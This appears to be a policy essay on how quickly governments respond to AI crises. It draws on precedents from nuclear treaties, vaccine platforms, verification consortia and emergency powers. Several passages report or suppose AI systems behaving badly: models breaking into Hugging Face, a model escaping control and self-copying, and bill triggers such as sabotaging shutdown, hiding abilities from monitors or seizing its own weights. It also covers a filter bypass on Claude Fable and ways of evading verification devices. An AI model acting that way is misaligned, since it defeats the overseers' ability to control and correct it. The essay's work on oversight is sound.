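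Building trust can take longer than any other part of the response to a crisis. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave the United States and the Soviet Union a strong reason to limit nuclear weapons, and within ten months, in August 1963, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most of these tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two governments could not agree on inspections, and even after the crisis neither was willing to admit enough inspectors. A quick agreement on AI after a crisis might likewise cover only what each country can check without entering the other's data centres.

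### How a quick decision can cause a slow response

Politicians sometimes save time by skipping discussions that they later have to hold anyway. WGBH's *What you need to know as the May 7 Real ID deadline* (2025) recounts how the official commission on the 11 September attacks warned that driving licences were too easy to get in the United States. In 2004 Congress told federal officials to negotiate new standards with the states, which issue the licences. Five months later Congress replaced that process with the REAL ID Act, which it attached to a spending bill for the military and tsunami relief.

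The states had not agreed to the Act, and many resisted it because of its cost and concerns about states' rights and residents' privacy. The first deadline was May 2008. Fox News' *Real ID deadline nears, lawmakers warn of privacy concerns* lists later deadlines in 2011, 2018 and 2020, and reports that only 23 states fully complied by 2016. The pandemic led to more postponements. Enforcement began on 7 May 2025, almost 20 years after the president signed the Act, and federal agencies could still phase it in, according to the TSA (2025). In April 2025, the TSA had announced that travellers without a compliant card would face extra screening and possible delays.

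REAL ID shows that a short A in the formula can lengthen I if the people who have to carry out a decision had no part in making it. AI companies, cloud providers and state governments could all be in that position after an emergency law. REAL ID is an extreme case, though, and negotiations with 50 states might have been slow too.

Political support for action can also fade before the work is finished. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that attention moves on, interest groups regain their influence, or another crisis begins. Congress tightened bank rules after the financial crisis, but in 2018 it loosened some of them for banks with less than $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below that threshold, collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that the looser approach had impeded supervision. Support for INPO has also weakened in places. *A critical moment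 for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several new nuclear companies are reluctant to join.

### Waiting for a crisis uses up warning time

Responding much faster may not make up for starting late. Suppose governments would normally need 60 months to set up a new inspection system, with 30 spent reaching agreement and 30 building equipment and training staff. If a crisis cuts the negotiations to six months and leaves the rest unchanged, the response takes 36 months, 24 fewer than normal.

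A government that waits for the crisis therefore comes out ahead only if the crisis happens within 24 months. If it happens in month 40, the system is ready in month 76, or 16 months later than if the government had started at once. In general, waiting helps only when

time until the crisis < normal response time − response time after a crisis

Supporters of the crisis argument can reply that starting at once was never politically possible, so the alternative to waiting for a crisis is no inspection system. That may be right about the treaty, but it is less convincing about the equipment and training, which one country can start work on alone. If engineers and trainers had already done 20 of their 30 months of work when the crisis came, the response would take 16 more months instead of 36.

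### Whether the response arrives before the worst harm

New rules on nuclear accidents came too late to help the people around Chernobyl, but governments had plenty of time to prepare for the next accident of the same severity, which happened at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011.

AI incidents could follow one another much faster. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law on banks after the financial crisis, came 22 months after the fall of Lehman Brothers. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 26-fold in that time. The next incident could therefore involve far more capable models.

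The hopeful argument therefore depends on a smaller disaster coming well before a larger one with a similar cause. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since criminals will probably break into many small organisations before anyone disables a national power grid. It is less plausible for an engineered pathogen that spreads between people, or for a model that escapes human control and copies itself widely. In those cases the first serious incident might also be the worst, and some of the damage might be irreversible.

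The first premise also conflicts with the third. An incident mild enough to leave time for a response may be too mild to create political will. The WannaCry attack came close to being such an incident. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, so many of the victims could have avoided it. A researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by registering a web address, and the subject soon lost much of its urgency outside security organisations.

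### Reasons to distrust the historical record

People tend to remember the crises that led to laws, which makes governments' record look better than it is. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, while about 30 died in the first months after Chernobyl. According to Watanabe, the UN's environment programme proposed conventions on chemical accidents modelled on the two nuclear ones. European governments did not sign a convention on industrial accidents that cross borders until 1992, and it did not take effect until 2000. It was harder to negotiate because it also covers prevention, but the chemical industry also had no equivalent of the IAEA, which had guidelines ready and a board that could call a meeting.

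Judgments about how fast governments act after a crisis depend as much on which response is examined as on which crisis is chosen. Diplomacy after Chernobyl looks quick if judged by the notification convention and slow if judged by the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three cases for variety and included failures, which is a strength, but three cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to reform. They also cite climate change as a global danger that has so far produced inadequate commitments.

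Rules written quickly can also be worse. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The government later used one section of the act to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015. After the financial crisis, lower-income countries were affected by rules they had little part in writing. An emergency AI law could restrict what caused the last incident but miss the next danger, or give officials powers that are hard to take back.

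Taking longer to write rules doesn't guarantee that they are good. The EU spent years on the AI Act and still had to postpone part of it. But a government that decides in weeks has less time to find mistakes and can more easily ignore people who would object.

### What the AI events of 2026 have changed

The clearest test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its skill at finding software flaws. On 2 June, 56 days later, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a sharp change of policy. *The Mythos Race* (Lohrmann, 2026) covers it alongside the expansion of Anthropic's Mythos programme, though officials may also have had other reasons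 for the order.

By comparison, President Joe Biden signed the first major American order on frontier AI in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. The White House took about nine months less to act after Mythos, but this comparison is rough because the events and administrations were very different. The faster order was also weaker. Biden's order legally required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2026 order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

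The order gives officials up to a month of extra warning, if companies cooperate. Whether officials can use the month depends on the assessment. The NSA sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The federation also wants public criteria for the "trusted partners" that may use a model early. It proposes adding independent research centres to the process and accepts that this would take more time.

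The next large incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation in response to a series of safety failures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it refers only vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was just "a start".

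Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to defend the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. This is a problem for the first premise of the hopeful argument. The incidents did create political will, but the White House used it for a voluntary accord that it could announce at once. California's lawsuit against OpenAI has more legal force, but it concerns tests that have already happened. European legislators finished postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules that summer, after Mythos and during the Hugging Face affair.

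The discovery of weaknesses in encryption led Anthropic and OpenAI to plan a faster migration to replacement standards. They did not say when they had originally planned to finish. If the date was similar to Google's target of 2029, they have cut about two years from the plan, though they still have to carry it out. They could change their plans so quickly because the replacement standards already existed.

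## Building technical platforms before they are needed

Vaccine developers want the kind of head start on new diseases that the post-quantum standards gave Anthropic and OpenAI. Their 100 Days Mission is the best-documented attempt to do most of an emergency response in advance, and IFP's proposals for AI verification follow a similar plan. The mission is also directly relevant to AI, which may make dangerous pathogens easier to create, though how much easier is disputed. IFP notes that the measured help AI gave novices was not significant as of mid-2025, but that models have kept improving on every biology benchmark.

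### When the clock starts and stops

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, leads the 100 Days Mission. The 100 days start when experts recognise a new pandemic threat and end when a vaccine is ready for initial authorisation and manufacture at scale, according to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*.

CEPI counts 326 days for the first COVID-19 vaccine, from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, to 2 December, when Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. A vaccine that took 100 days would have been ready on 20 April.

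Different groups start the 100 Days Mission clock at different events. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the mission, started it for the 2026 Ebola outbreak when the WHO declared an international emergency (IPPS, *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus*, 2026). The COVID-19 vaccine took 307 days from the equivalent declaration.

Both rules leave out the time needed to discover the outbreak. In the Vaccine Insights interview *From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera, 2026), CEPI's strategy director said that the clock starts only after someone has detected and characterised the threat. In 2026 this took longer than it should have, because the usual field test for Ebola detects the common Zaire species but not the Bundibugyo species that was spreading. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) says this gap in testing substantially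 delayed efforts to confirm and isolate cases.

The 100 days also end early, at authorisation. Health workers still have to deliver the doses after that, and people need time to develop immunity, so the 100 days cover only the middle of the response time.

### Moving work ahead of the outbreak

CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), based on joint research with the consultancy McKinsey, estimates how far each stage could shrink.

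| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | Best existing practice | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory tests and first doses | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Large trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease | 16 weeks | 15 weeks | Continues after authorisation |
| Filing and review | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |

Developing a vaccine with the best existing practice would take at least 36 weeks, and CEPI puts the total at 250 to 300 days. The 100-day plan would cut this to 14 weeks. Authorising the vaccine before the large trial has a result would save 15 of the 22 weeks. Regulators would rely on the immune response in early trials and allow the vaccine only for people at high risk while the large trial continued.

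Most of the remaining time saving therefore depends on regulators accepting weaker evidence. CEPI would ask for this only for a very dangerous disease and with safeguards. Russia and China authorised COVID-19 vaccines on this kind of evidence in the summer of 2020. CEPI finds no evident harm from those decisions, but none of the stricter regulators followed.

The other savings come from work done before the outbreak:

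- Vaccine platforms: developers keep the same delivery method and change only the part that is specific to the virus. Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 42 days after the genome appeared.
- Prototype vaccines: fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in humans. A tested vaccine against one member of a family gives developers a starting point for its relatives, which is how CEPI hopes to reach human trials in five weeks.
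- Standing trial networks: hospitals keep trained staff and agreed protocols ready. Together with earlier signs of immunity, which usually takes 14 to 21 days to observe, this should cut testing to eight weeks.
- Reserved manufacturing: factories stay in use between outbreaks and switch to the new vaccine within days or weeks. The first experimental batch of an mRNA vaccine should take no more than five weeks.
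- Agreed regulatory evidence: regulators decide in advance which safety data can carry over from earlier vaccines on the same platform. This helps cut the review to a week. Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, also want one trusted regulator's emergency authorisation to trigger a shorter review in other countries.

CEPI found that handovers and internal approvals between stages, which normally add about 12 months to vaccine development, took less than three weeks during COVID-19. Developers did this by letting expert teams make decisions with incomplete data and by paying for the next stage before they knew whether the last one had succeeded.

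### How many deaths a 100-day vaccine might have prevented

Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that developing and deploying vaccines within 100 days of the virus's identification would have averted 8.33 million COVID-19 deaths. They fitted a model of how the virus spread to excess deaths in 180 countries, then ran it again with the earlier vaccines, according to Immunization Economics' *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024).

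The headline figure assumes that governments would have kept the same restrictions they did. Governments might well have lifted them sooner once people had vaccines, in which case earlier vaccines would have prevented fewer deaths but spared people months of lockdown. The model also assumes that deployment would have sped up along with development. The official count was only 1.6 million deaths when Britain authorised the first vaccine, so even allowing for uncounted deaths, much of the estimated benefit must come from vaccines reaching people earlier in 2021.

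The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Barnsley was a research student, reports that 4.8 million of the averted deaths would have been in low- and middle-income countries. According to VaccineNation, the estimate of total deaths averted rises to 11.01 million with more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems. The 100-day target does not measure these improvements, which account for the extra 2.7 million.

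### Quick trials without a proven vaccine

Four recent outbreaks show how much the start of a trial depends on earlier work. The times in the table run from each country's declaration of an outbreak.

| Outbreak | What was ready | First trial dose in the country | Proof that the vaccine works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | Vaccine candidates, but no doses in the country | None; doses arrived after 79 days | No |
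| Marburg virus, Rwanda, 2024 | Doses of a vaccine already tested for safety | 9 days | No |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Doses and a trial plan, both in the country | 4 days | No |
| Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026 | Early designs with limited animal data | 199 days for a vaccine made for this virus | Not yet |

When a virus broke out in Uganda in 2022, vaccine doses arrived after the last patient had recovered. Researchers then kept doses in the country and prepared a trial. When the same virus returned in 2025, they vaccinated the first contacts of patients four days after officials declared the outbreak. But there were only 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine protected anyone. Rwanda vaccinated more than 1,700 people, mostly health workers, during an outbreak of its own, which also ended without showing whether vaccination worked.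 Good contact tracing and hospital care can stop a small outbreak before a trial has enough cases to measure a vaccine's effect.

The Bundibugyo outbreak was large enough to provide proof, but less preparation had been done. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains that researchers had known about the virus since 2007 but had concentrated on the Zaire species, which caused most earlier Ebola outbreaks. Some parts of the response were very fast. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and other specialists within three days of the emergency declaration. Once the Serum Institute of India had the materials, it made doses of Oxford University's vaccine in two weeks.

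According to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), the first volunteer received a dose 80 days after the first case was reported, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. That was still almost ten weeks after the emergency declaration, and the 100-day plan allows five weeks. The doses were made in 14 days, but this could not make up for delays in other steps the trial needed. Laboratories had useful blood samples from survivors but lost time agreeing on how to move them across borders, and few facilities could run the necessary animal tests. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues similarly found in interviews and exercises that the main barriers were "often operational rather than technical".

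On day 100, two Bundibugyo vaccines were in early safety trials and none was approved. A trial to test whether vaccines prevent the disease began in late October with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the Zaire species, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). Oxford's vaccine joined the trial on 30 November, day 197. By then the DRC had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

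CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses. Delivery could therefore follow quickly if the vaccine works, but the money spent on the doses is lost if it fails.

The comparison with the 100-day goal is a little unfair, because more than 100 armed groups operate in the region, making trials dangerous and contact tracing difficult. CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that the outbreak was a "real-world stress test" of the mission, not a failure. But Lurie and Kelland acknowledge that the faster response had not changed the course of the epidemic by August. Neighbouring Uganda had far fewer cases and ended its Bundibugyo outbreak through quick public health work, without a licensed vaccine, according to Gavi's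 *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026).

### Paying for readiness between outbreaks

Preparation is easy to cut because nobody notices the loss until the next outbreak. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It had cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine that May. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed. One of the two Bundibugyo vaccines that reached trials the following year used Moderna's mRNA platform, with funding from CEPI.

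The organisations that run the mission also have money problems. A hundred days into the Bundibugyo emergency, CEPI was still asking for $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. IPPS's mandate ends in February 2027, and it plans to hand its tracking to a successor. In its fourth annual implementation report, IPPS found "encouraging progress" but warned that "significant work remains", according to Collin-Lefebvre's summary in *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*.

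### Four conditions for a useful platform

The record of these vaccines suggests that a platform needs four things:

- A reusable core: most of the product stays the same from one emergency to the next. Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine uses the same modified virus as its COVID-19 vaccine, so regulators already had a great deal of safety data.
- Rehearsed steps: people have practised the handovers as well as the technical work. A shipping agreement that nobody has signed can hold up a laboratory that has everything else.
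- Paid standing capacity: someone keeps staff employed and equipment running when there is no emergency.
- A predictable family of threats: developers can't know the next virus, but they can prepare for its relatives.

The last condition is only partly met even for vaccines. Bundibugyo belongs to one of the best-studied virus families, but developers still lacked the data they needed on the virus itself.

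### IFP's plan for AI verification

IFP wants to prepare the equipment for checking AI agreements in a similar way. An AI Verification Consortium, led by CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre) and the AI industry, would decide what governments and companies need to be able to check, set dates for having each technology ready and pay teams to develop it. IFP thinks philanthropists could start the consortium alone, but that it may need the government to get rival companies to work together and to say which checks an international agreement would require.

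The consortium would organise three main projects. The first is a set of hardware testbeds where engineers could test verification devices, tamper with them and break them. A full rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, which is too much for most research groups.

An adversarial contest would follow, in which each team would get a budget and a cluster of AI chips drawing less than a megawatt, or roughly 1,000 H100s. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips and could install monitoring equipment on one another's clusters by mutual consent. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another team had broken one. IFP also proposes smaller prizes for well-defined problems, such as using a data centre's power readings to work out what kind of job it is running.

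Finally, the consortium would build a data centre in which every part of the verification system worked together at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilots in which intelligence agencies would try to evade the checks.

Rehearsal is the plan's strongest point. A contest could reveal technical problems and also practical ones, such as who may open a faulty sensor or what happens when two sides disagree about a reading. To reveal the practical problems, the mock agreements would need to include the legal and diplomatic steps, which contributed to delays in the Bundibugyo trials.

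It does less well on standing capacity. A prize rewards a team once, after which the team can break up. The consortium's grants could keep engineers employed, but only if the funding continued for years while there was no agreement to verify. Factories would also need to be ready to mass-produce devices, much as CEPI's partners keep vaccine plants in use between outbreaks.

Verification equipment may have a reusable core, depending on its design. A system that re-runs a sample of declared work could check compliance with a cap on training or, as IFP suggests, with a promise by AI companies not to train models on certain dangerous virology data. But AI companies replace their chips every few years, and a device built for one generation may not fit the next. A prototype vaccine stays useful longer because the virus family it targets changes much more slowly.

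The threat is also harder to predict, because nobody knows what governments will want to limit. Suppose preparation cuts the response time from 36 months to 12, but only if the equipment can check the agreement that governments eventually sign. Equipment that can check one of four equally likely agreements would save six months on average, and equipment that can check three of them would save 18. The consortium would therefore gain more from a device that checks several plausible agreements adequately than from one that checks a single agreement perfectly. IFP would ask governments and companies early on which agreements might be useful.

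### Standing systems for software repair

Emergency software repair meets the four conditions better. Maintainers use the same tools to test and release a fix for almost any flaw, and they use them every week, so they get much of their rehearsal through ordinary work. In August 2025, the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether AI systems could find and fix flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software and fixed 43 of them.

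Many software flaws are also of a predictable kind. In older programming languages, a program can read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should not, and attackers can use these mistakes to take control. IFP supports a project called the Great Refactor, in which AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a language that prevents most of these mistakes. The project aims to secure the most important software libraries before 2030. It would remove whole classes of flaws at once, including flaws nobody had found, whereas Project Glasswing looks for individual flaws.

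A translation can introduce new mistakes, however, and Rust does not protect against stolen passwords or weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The shortage of people is a bigger gap than the technology. Volunteers maintain much open-source software in their spare time, and they have no reserve team, comparable to a reserved vaccine factory, to help when thousands of reports arrive at once. IFP's Operation Patchlight would pay for some of this capacity, but only for three years. IFP also wants internet, cloud and security companies to share data so they can follow an AI-driven attack across thousands of targets, and says the systems for this do not yet exist.

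### When the opponent adapts

A virus may evade a vaccine through chance mutation, but a government that wants to break an AI agreement will study the monitoring equipment to find a way around it. IFP expects both sides to have strong incentives to cheat, including by tampering with the devices, and wants developers to keep improving the devices as testers find new attacks.

Test results are weaker evidence for a monitoring device than for a vaccine, because people may deliberately look for the device's flaws. If a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of cases in a trial, it should protect about nine in ten vaccinated people who would otherwise have fallen ill, because those for whom it failed are no more likely to be exposed to the virus. But if a monitoring device blocks 99 out of 100 ways of cheating, a company that knows the hundredth can use it every time. If no team defeats the device in a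 contest, that shows only that the participants, who had less time and money than a state would have, could not find a way to cheat.

Bringing in intelligence agencies, as IFP recommends, would make the test more demanding. But an agency that found a flaw in equipment meant for both countries might prefer to keep it secret and use it. Publishing flaws would tell cheats where to look, although keeping them secret would give the other country less reason to trust the equipment.

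Verification also differs from vaccination because it requires a rival's trust. A country can vaccinate its own people without asking a rival, but a verification device is useless if the rival refuses to install it. Chinese officials could reasonably distrust a device that an American consortium had designed and American intelligence agencies had tested. IFP also recommends that the two governments prepare verification measures together. Joint design might be slower at first, but it could avoid a long argument later about whose equipment to use.

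Even vaccine platforms are less useful against an opponent who can adapt to them. In a foreword to the report by Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues, CEPI's chair, Jane Halton, argues that natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks all require the same response systems. That is true of trial networks and factories, but a library of prototype vaccines is less dependable against a deliberate outbreak, because someone designing a pathogen could try to make one that the prototypes do not cover.

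Attackers can also turn a software repair system against its users. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A system that can repair millions of computers within hours could infect them just as quickly, so its operators must protect it better than the software it repairs. Some of the checks that keep it safe will slow every emergency fix.

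## Emergency powers and laws drafted in advance

A monitoring device or a repair system is useful in an emergency only if someone has the authority to order its use. Governments can prepare that authority in three ways. A standby authority is already law, so officials only have to declare that its conditions are met. A bill drafted in advance saves drafting time, but legislators still have to pass it. A treaty text drafted in advance saves part of the negotiation, but governments still have to agree on it, sign it and usually ratify it.

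Suppose a law takes four months to write, eight to pass and one to apply, or 13 months in total. A finished draft cuts this to nine months, and a standby authority cuts it to one. If legislators respond to a crisis by passing the law in a week, most of the remaining delay is the four months of writing. A draft therefore saves the largest share of the time when legislators suddenly become willing to act.

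### Powers already in force

The table covers five existing laws that a government might use in an AI emergency.

| Law | Who activates it | When it ends | Withhold a model? | Stop a data centre? | Demand information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency | After a year, unless the president renews it | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | Only through other laws |
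| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | With the emergency | From foreigners | Only if foreigners have an interest in it | Yes, if foreigners are involved |
| US Defense Production Act | The president, with no emergency needed for most powers | When Congress stops renewing it | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if there is no time | After 7 days without Parliament's approval, or 30 days at most, though ministers can start again | Probably | Probably | Probably |
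| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | The Council of the EU | After six months, unless the Council extends it | No | No | Only about supplies needed in the crisis |

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency. A declaration gives the president access to more than 100 powers in other laws, none of which mentions AI. The president must name the powers he intends to use.

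The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It provides a stronger basis for keeping a model from foreign users than for stopping an American company from running its own model in the United States. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block a ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A company could argue that a model's answers are exempt too.

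Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to get companies to produce what national defence required. The Act lets officials give government orders priority and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Lawyers might stretch the allocation power to cover computing power, but using it to keep a model off the market would be new. The Act is more useful for obtaining information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests.

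The British law is the broadest. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, ministers can do by regulation almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do. They must first be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing laws may be too slow or too weak. No government has used these powers. Mason notes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials still dispute why ministers did not use them for COVID-19.

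The EU's emergency law, which has applied since May 2026, is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders. The AI Act gives the European Commission a more relevant power, which it can use without an emergency. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

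### How the US government took Claude offline

In June 2026 the US government got a frontier model taken off the market within hours, without using any of the laws in the table. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

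An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's filters, according to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

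The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited an export control rule that lets officials require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither requires the president to declare an emergency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends similar private letters to companies that sell chips to China.

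Using such a letter to cut off access to a model was new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet does not count as an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter covered foreigners everywhere, although the rule about military intelligence names particular countries.

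On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

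Whether the order was necessary is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and says other public models could find the same flaws. Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass, which shows the bypass was real. But officials have not published evidence of how dangerous it was.

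The order was quick because it needed no vote or hearing and concerned one company that ran the models on its own servers and chose to comply. The same letter could not have recalled an open-weight model. Such an order may also be harder to use a second time. A customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether the order was legal, so another company could challenge the next one. Some European lawmakers called the shutdown an American "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI, which would eventually put more models beyond the reach of US orders.

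The government also got a delay by asking OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June and held back the public release until July. Perez notes that this relied on voluntary agreements. A request can be as fast as an order, but a company can refuse it.

### Keeping emergency powers temporary

Emergency powers can stay in force after the emergency has passed. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 46 years later because every president had renewed it. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

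Under the British law, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, whereas an American emergency continues if Congress does nothing. With short deadlines, officials may have to justify an extension before they understand the danger. Under a 30-day limit, a government waiting for an assessment that took eleven weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, would have to renew its order twice on incomplete evidence.

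Courts can also limit emergency powers, but their speed varies. President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. The court took about a year to strike down the tariffs that President Trump began imposing under IEEPA in February 2025. Even the steel ruling took three times as long as the Fable shutdown. An automatic expiry date and a quick review therefore protect a company better than an ordinary lawsuit when an order lasts only weeks.

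The danger of abuse is greater when an order is secret. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Outsiders can't test that suspicion without knowing the government's reasons. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts.

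Perez proposes that every emergency order should give its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and state what must happen before the system can restart. Anyone affected should get a prompt review. Under these rules, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to tell Anthropic at once what to fix.

### Proposed powers for AI emergencies

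Chatham House recommends that governments write emergency powers for AI now and define the conditions that activate them. The powers would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how a system operates, and open international channels for crisis response. They would take effect automatically, subject to public scrutiny and limits set by courts.

Activating emergency powers automatically when a set condition is met could save days of argument about whether an event counts as an emergency. But this works only if people can quickly agree that the condition has been met, and for AI, reaching that agreement is often the slow part. A false alarm would also cause a shutdown unless someone could intervene. A safer version might give officials automatic access to information but still require a named minister to order a shutdown.

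The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July. It covers companies that offer AI systems to others, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend a particular account. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after any of the following:

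- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for instance by getting access to its own weights without permission.

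A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

These triggers are narrow, which limits abuse but could also make the power useless when it is most needed. The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so strong evidence that one is about to occur would not be enough. Incidents during structured testing are exempt. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company could have argued that this exemption applied, although the government could have answered that the models had left the test environment.

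The bill also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Read literally, it exempts a product in its first year too, because the product earned nothing the year before. The secretary could correct these gaps when updating the definitions. Perez adds that the orders would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting a system. As of October, Congress had not passed the bill.

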